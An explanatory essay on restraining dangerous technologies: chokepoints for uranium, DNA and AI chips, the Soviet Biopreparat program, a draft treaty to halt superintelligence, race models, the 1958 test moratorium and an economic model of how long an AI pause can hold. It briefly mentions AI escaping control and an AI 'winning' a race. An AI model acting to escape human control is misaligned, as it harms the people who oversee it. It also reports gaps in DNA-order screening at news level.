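Some people have been right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies discouraged independent thinking so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. The case for acting alone is also weaker for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing a bacterium that spreads through the soil.

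The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block a joint decision, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The most reluctant member then decides the outcome, so a single country can prevent an agreement that needs every country's signature.

These remedies depend on goodwill, so they do nothing to stop a government that wants a secret weapon or a person who wants to cause a disaster. Stopping such actors usually means denying them something they need.

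### Three chokepoints

A chokepoint is a scarce input that lets governments control a technology. The three most important chokepoints differ in how much outsiders can see and how long the control is likely to last.

| Input | What outsiders can observe | Who controls the supply | What weakens control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Enrichment plants, reactors and stocks of uranium and plutonium | Governments and a few licensed companies | Smaller and more efficient enrichment plants |
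| Made-to-order DNA | Customers and the sequences they order | Specialized companies in many countries | Benchtop machines and better methods of assembly |
| Advanced AI chips | Chip sales, large data centers and their power use | A handful of manufacturers | Better algorithms, more efficient chips and new suppliers |

Governments have the most experience enforcing restraint with fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agency's inspectors long concentrated on what countries had declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret program, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997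 the agency approved broader powers to look for undeclared material in countries that agree to them.

Hiding an enrichment plant has also become easier. The gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the first American bombs, was one of the largest buildings in the world. Iran later built a centrifuge plant small enough to fit inside a mountain. Western intelligence agencies found it before it was finished, so control still worked to some extent. But laser enrichment could make future plants even smaller.

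Many DNA companies compare orders with lists of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening has been largely voluntary and is easy to get around. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Canadian scientists had already recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for around $100,000. DNA is also harder to control than uranium because a laboratory can copy it cheaply, so one successful order may be enough.

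The supply of AI chips is highly concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 leading chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

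Chips become outdated within a few years, whereas enriched uranium lasts practically forever, so cutting off the supply of chips steadily weakens a cheater. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model, while they can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is.

### What escapes control gets stronger

Compute is only one input to AI. Carlsmith points out that algorithms are much harder to restrain, because improving them doesn't require such expensive and conspicuous equipment. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developers pause and a hidden project has a share *s* of their computing power, it catches up once the requirement has halved log_2(1/*s*) times:

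| Hidden project's share | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 percent | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1 percent | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

Finding 99 percent of the world's chips instead of 90 percent therefore adds only about two years to a pause at the central estimate. A real pause would probably last longer than the table's estimates, because algorithm research needs experiments, which need chips. But AI systems that do research could make algorithms improve faster than they did before 2024.

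Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could make a ban on such research work within its borders, since most people obey a law that the state seriously enforces. He thinks controls on computing power could give reasonable confidence in restraint between rivals for at least a few years.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a determined government can hide a weapons program when nobody has the right to inspect it. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the convention, the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons.

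The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective purpose. Since the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, compliance depends largely on intent. The negotiators did not provide for inspections or require countries to declare their laboratories. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

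The Soviet Union expanded its existing military program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering would produce better weapons. Around 1973 the government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that developed drugs and vaccines. At its height, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people, and estimates for the whole program, including military laboratories, reach about 60,000. Researchers in the program worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce about 300 tons of anthrax in under a year if war came. Many people in the program assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

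In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody could investigate on site. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were able to do so in the early 1990s, and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

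The West learned the scale of the program from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, for access, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and kept them away from some equipment. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the program in detail. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, but these stopped within a few years. Outsiders have never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories.

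The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefense.

Inspections might not have stopped Biopreparat, since visitors saw so little in 1991. But they would have made it harder to hide, and a right to investigate Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have exposed the violation a decade earlier. The case also suggests that a project with thousands of employees can stay secret for years, since the first senior defector appeared about 16 years after Biopreparat began.

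### A draft agreement to halt AI

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. It shows in detail how the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher proposed might work. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but most of the provisions below appear only in the MIRI text.

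The rules for training an AI model depend on the number of arithmetic operations involved:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
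| More than 10^23, on a model that already exists | Banned |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold that lawmakers often use, and some models from 2025 already exceed it. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous.

Within 120 days, every country would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. It would update its list of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to the facilities and could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also limit connections between chips to speeds that allow running a finished model but not training a large one. New chips would be supervised from the factory onward.

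Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would take a long time to break the main rule. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 27 days. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Tracking them is conceivable because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, though millions of people know the basics.

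To find hidden sites, the draft relies on national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Whistleblowers and their families would be entitled to asylum, a sensible provision given that the West learned about Biopreparat from a defector. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

Ordering those inspections requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. This is a serious weakness, because either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it. The AI draft also lets a country with credible evidence of a violation use sabotage or military force as a last resort, without the council's approval. A country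 whose request had been vetoed might therefore have to choose between accepting the uncertainty and attacking a site it had never inspected.

Scher and colleagues believed their design would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they saw no political will for it. The design concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so inspectors would also have to check how people used existing models. The draft's commentary says this would be much harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

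### The price of watching everyone

No chokepoint would help against a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery. For such cases, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, and he thinks savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it.

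Lost liberty would be harder to recover. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, about 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned. A system like this would take years to build, so it might have to exist before anyone discovered the weapon. Bostrom accepts that even keeping it on standby would make oppression more likely, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

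Maxwell Tabarrok, who favors faster research, argues that a global enforcer would itself be an existential danger. It would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want its own nuclear weapons and powerful AI, and nobody else would be free to develop defenses against them. Tabarrok adds that governments often fail to solve problems they could solve. For example, most countries subsidize farming in ways that economists have criticized for generations, because a small group benefits and votes accordingly. If someone proposed granting the enforcer's powers only for a dangerous period, he would ask how anyone could take them back.

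Governments have killed tens of millions of their own citizens, far more than any private group has, so the danger of tyranny is better documented than most black balls. If global policing cut the risk of a technological catastrophe from 10 to 2 percent, it would still do more harm than good if it carried more than about an 8 percent chance of permanent tyranny, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. Global policing could be an acceptable gamble if people could already make nuclear bombs in their kitchens, but it is a poor one against a weapon that nobody has identified.

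Carlsmith has a similar worry about much less ambitious plans. He fears that international restraint would tend to concentrate AI development in a single project, or to depend on one country using AI-powered military superiority to make the others comply, because great powers have no neutral regulator above them. Splitting oversight among several bodies, publishing more information and setting expiry dates would reduce the danger, but he still counts it among his main concerns.

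Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. That is a strong point if superintelligence is near. But their draft treaty would also concentrate power. The United States and China could amend it for every other member, and countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

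### Watching facilities instead of people

The amount of surveillance needed to enforce restraint depends on the type of vulnerability. Individuals who could destroy a city alone have to be caught before they act, which is why Bostrom considers the panopticon for such cases. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so governments can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. When the danger comes from states, watching ordinary citizens does little good. Bostrom notes that strong control at home may even have made past wars bloodier by helping governments raise taxes and armies.

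A technology that anyone will one day be able to use may at first be difficult to use. Bostrom describes a period of perhaps several years in which only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse a new biological technique. Screening the people who work there would reduce the risk during that time, and others could use the delay to prepare defenses.

Most proposed restraints are closer to monitoring specific facilities and transactions than to a panopticon. The IAEA can monitor 700 nuclear facilities without monitoring people's homes, and a rule for DNA suppliers affects customers only when they place an order. Tabarrok's objection has much less force against such measures, because an agency that can shut down a data center has no power over what people say or how they vote. A government could still abuse a list of AI researchers or a right to enter laboratories, so these powers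 need court supervision and an expiry date.

Chokepoints weaken as enrichment plants shrink, DNA machines spread and algorithms improve, so inspectors must watch more and smaller sites to keep the same level of control. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They propose restricting a few thousand researchers now to avoid watching everyone later. Another option is to accept that controlling facilities will work only for a limited time, and to finish the protective work before that time runs out.

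## Would rivals overtake whoever holds back?

Inspectors are useful only if countries agree to hold back, and each country may fear that a less careful rival will go ahead. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the leaders of the Manhattan Project believe there is a 1 percent chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and finding out whether it would takes ten years. They would fear that Hitler might not wait that long.

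Waiting might not even avoid the 1 percent risk, because Germany could take it instead. Let *q* be the chance that Germany tests a bomb if the Americans wait, and *D* the harm of a Nazi nuclear monopoly as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Going ahead is the lesser evil if

*q* × (0.01 + 0.99*D*) > 0.01

If *q* is 50 percent, the Americans should go ahead as long as a Nazi monopoly would be at least 1 percent as bad as extinction, which most of them would have believed. If *q* is 10 percent, the monopoly would have to be at least 9 percent as bad as extinction, and if *q* is 1 percent, it would have to be just as bad.

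The decision therefore depends heavily on how close the rival is, which is easy to misjudge. Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb, and Allied investigators knew this by the end of 1944. Bostrom notes that many Manhattan Project scientists had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb but continued after Germany's defeat. The first test took place ten weeks after the surrender.

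### Winning by skipping safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how much safety competitors would give up to win. They had AI in mind, but the model fits any race in which coming first brings a large advantage. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

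A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss are equal when

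*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *e* at 1 and *μ* at 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, all with *μ* at 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
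|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them generally make disaster more likely. But extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than skipping safety precautions and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

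More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader drops its precautions if the second team is close behind. This makes agreements harder to design, since rivals who agree to hold back need to know what the others are doing, and if the agreement collapses, they will also know how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues point out, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

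In the model, teams cannot agree to stop, and one team's safety research never helps another. But people's behavior follows some of the same logic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They had far less at stake than a government would, but the experiment suggests that better information about the danger won't by itself stop people from taking risks when they are losing.

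Real races may also include people who don't believe in the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 had a realistic chance of coming first, but skipping safety would have given a program a better chance than its resources alone would have.

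### Is it really an arms race?

Katja Grace thinks people often assume that AI is an arms race without checking whether the incentives fit. In AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, she compares three simple games. In each, building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. The first game has no risk of extinction. In the second, everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds. In the third, this happens half the time. One player's expected payoffs are:

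| Game | Neither builds | You build alone | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everyone | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building destroys everyone half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. In the second game, neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does. In the third, each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

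If *p* is the chance that building destroys everyone, a player whose rival holds back gets 9 − 20*p* from building and 0 from holding back. A player whose rival builds gets −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from holding back. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player does best by copying the other, and above 90 percent each does best by holding back whatever the other does.

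The 45 percent threshold depends on payoffs that Grace made up for illustration, which treat extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. Many people who worry about AI would put *p* well below that threshold, which seems to favor the arms-race picture. But if extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, players should copy each other whenever *p* is between 8 and 90 percent. Restraint is then stable, and requires no sacrifice from either side, as long as each is confident that the other is holding back.

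Two rivals can also disagree about *p*. Suppose one government puts it at 2 percent and the other at 30. The first will build whatever the other does. The second would prefer that nobody build, but if it expects the first to build, its best choice is to build too. One skeptical government can therefore start a race that the other doesn't want. Evidence that changes the skeptical government's mind may do more good than a treaty it considers unnecessary.

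Going slowly can be the best selfish choice even against a rival who is racing. In one of Grace's more detailed examples, an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival does no safety work but benefits from half of yours. If you also race, you have a 50 percent chance of winning. If you put everything into safety, you are certain to lose the race, but the rival's AI is half as dangerous. This roughly halves the chance of a bad outcome, from 14 percent to 7, but raises the chance that your rival spoils a good outcome from 2.5 percent to 5. Going slowly works here only if the rival uses your research, and it would fail if you thought the rival's values were much worse than your own.

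Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may hold treasure or hostile soldiers, and no city can tell which by watching others pull theirs in. In a 2023 article for Time, she wrote that the winner of a race to build advanced AI might be the AI itself. She also warned that a researcher or investor may gain a great deal from coming first even if which company wins makes no difference to most people.

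She says that whether racing is a mistake depends on many uncertain numbers, and her argument doesn't settle the question. But it does mean that anyone who cites the race as a reason to accept danger needs to show that winning would be worthwhile. That would be hard to show for mirror bacteria, because the first country to create them would gain little and might infect its own people and crops, much as in the second game.

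### The test moratorium of 1958

The United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to compete over nuclear weapons, yet neither tested one between November 1958 and September 1961. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet government acted first, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure. The Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one.

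Before deciding on a moratorium, President Dwight Eisenhower, British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to have scientists study whether outsiders could detect secret nuclear tests. That summer the scientists met and recommended a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The three countries then opened treaty talks in Geneva and suspended testing while they negotiated. In the weeks before the suspension began, both superpowers rushed to carry out dozens of tests.

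The American suspension of nuclear testing was supposed to last a year. Time reported in 1959 that it worried the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, mostly because it held back work on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower overruled them and extended the suspension for two months. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the suspension, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

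The negotiators could not agree on inspections. Small underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans and British wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. A chronology in Time records that the Soviet Union had accepted such visits in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. One reason, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, was that Soviet leaders had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver and feared that inspectors would find out. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

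John F. Kennedy took office in 1961 with no treaty in place. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that whether to resume testing dominated his administration's early arms control discussions. On September 1, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union started a series of more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes Kennedy's complaint that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation." The United States was able to set off a small underground explosion two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

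This was a breakout, meaning a sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. The moratorium covered explosions but not preparations for them, and nobody had the right to look for those preparations. Still, the two enemies held back for nearly three years, much longer than skeptics would have predicted. The breakout also did limited damage, because both countries already had enough weapons to deter an attack and the Americans could start testing again before the Soviets gained a decisive lead.

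### Banning what rivals can see

Negotiators avoided the inspection problem by leaving out the tests that were hardest to detect. According to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, the Soviet Union thought instruments outside a country's borders were enough to check compliance. In July 1963, Khrushchev signaled that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. Within weeks the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which covered only explosions that each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

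The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until December 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure each other's explosions.

A comprehensive ban on nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has not entered into force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. Even so, it has more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and only North Korea exploded a nuclear device in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998.

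Better detection let nuclear rivals accept more restraints over time. But they first banned what they could observe, which only partly overlapped with what made nuclear weapons dangerous. The test-ban treaties also took decades to negotiate, and the basic facts about detecting an explosion stayed the same throughout. Negotiators have less time if the technology they are trying to restrain improves during the talks.

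### Why a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study how quickly that time runs out for AI. It extends Gan's earlier model of a single developer to two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the gap might suggest.

The reason is that the follower makes progress in two ways, by its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If research speed is constant, the follower catches up after

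ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 0.132, this comes to 12 months. A follower that copied nothing would need only about six, because its own research would not slow down as it drew near.

The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it to estimate that copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly. If Chinese companies depend less on American ideas than that estimate implies, a pause by the United States alone would have to be shorter.

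### When one country's caution raises the risk

Gan then compares rules that the leader might adopt while the follower races. The first column of figures assumes that the first country to build AI better than top human experts in every field can end the danger from the other. The second assumes that the danger continues until both have built it. Catastrophe here means a disastrous failure or loss of control in either country.

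| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever its own monthly risk reaches a limit | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

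The last two rules make the leader safer. The limit on monthly risk, for example, lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the leader's own program from 75 to 65 percent, ignoring the follower. But both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower can then nearly catch up, and it is assumed to learn about safety only half as fast. The early pause does much better because it comes while both sides' models are still fairly weak.

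The second column is a strong reason not to rely on the first. If the leader can't protect the world from the follower's AI, a year's pause by the leader barely reduces the risk. In that case, if the leader shared its safety research and the follower adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk after the pause would fall from 94 to 47 percent.

### An agreement with a clock

Both countries could also stop together and continue only their safety research, so neither would lose its position relative to the other. If the first to finish ends the danger, the risk would be 7 percent after 24 months of compliance and 2.3 percent after 36 months.

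But each country might be tempted to advance in secret, and the temptation grows during the pause because both keep doubling their computing power every six months, as in Gan's earlier model. At the start of the pause, a follower that broke the agreement would need 12 months to overtake the halted leader. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between their best models would not have changed. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow after a year.

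To see whether an agreement can survive this, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. A country that breaks out and is caught in time ends up in an open race. Deterrence then requires a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than complying. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep up the same 32 percent chance, and this costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint over a race and won't pay more than that for monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, payment and deterrence are both possible only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. That stops being true 18.9 months into the pause.

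Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

| Change | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
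| The follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader also shrinks, instead of staying at 12 months | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes mutual restraint safer, and so more attractive than a breakout. Cheaper monitoring lets countries pay for more of it. The calculation stops at 31.8 months because by then the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret program could catch up.

These dates are not forecasts, since Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. Gan also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the halted leader, even though in the main scenario the leader would restart and still finish first. Deterrence in the model is weak protection, because a country that did break out would escape timely detection 68 percent of the time.

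The payoffs also assume a lower risk than the 80 percent used in the rest of the model. When Gan uses the model's own risks, the leader at first fears a race too much to restart development after catching a cheater, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, cooperation offers less benefit and ends almost immediately. The exact months therefore deserve little confidence. The mechanism is more convincing, because a growing stock of chips makes cheating faster under a wide range of assumptions. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow this process directly.

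### Governments and companies in late 2026

AI dominated the opening of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) recounts that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

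Less than an hour after Guterres spoke, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Associated Press). He accepted that superintelligence would bring challenges, as every major technology does, but compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to predictions about global warming that he considers false. In Grace's terms, he puts *p* close to zero, and a government that believes this will see AI development only as an arms race.

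*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because he said the country would lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead.

Qi's article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who regard the American argument over speed as a disagreement about how to contain China, and who want major economies to coordinate more. They were not speaking for the government. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said that AI should always remain under human control, and objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back. China has therefore endorsed human control of AI in general terms, but this falls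 far short of accepting inspectors or a limit on its own models.

The American companies that favor a slowdown do not want to lose their lead either. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI." Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. One reason, Amodei told ChinaTalk, is that if the United States and China were neck and neck, both would find it rational to keep pushing ahead because the technology has so much economic and military value.

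Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in the best models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

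In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States can slow down without being overtaken by China, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. That advantage should become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research, since more chips will mean more AI researchers. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on China not pooling its resources more effectively than American companies can.

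A nine-to-one advantage may still be too small for a long agreement. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. If China had a ninth of America's computing power and used the same share of it for research as America does, it would depend much less on copying. Gan's figures suggest that cooperation would then last between 2.5 and 8 months instead of 18.9, if the six-month lag stayed the same. Protecting American methods from theft would help. In the main example, the follower catches up 2.9 months later if the rate of copying is halved, and 1.3 months later if the growth of its research capacity is halved.

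A lead has another drawback for an agreement, because the follower has to want the agreement too. In Gan's main example, each country gets half of the control over AI, whether the agreement fails and they race or they both hold back. If the leader's share is 60 percent, the follower gains less from restraint, and the last month of cooperation falls from 18.9 to 2.9. If the leader's share is 45 percent, the last month rises to 25.7. Conceding China a somewhat larger share would therefore prolong the agreement about as much as matched safety research would, but Amodei's condition seems to exclude that kind of concession.
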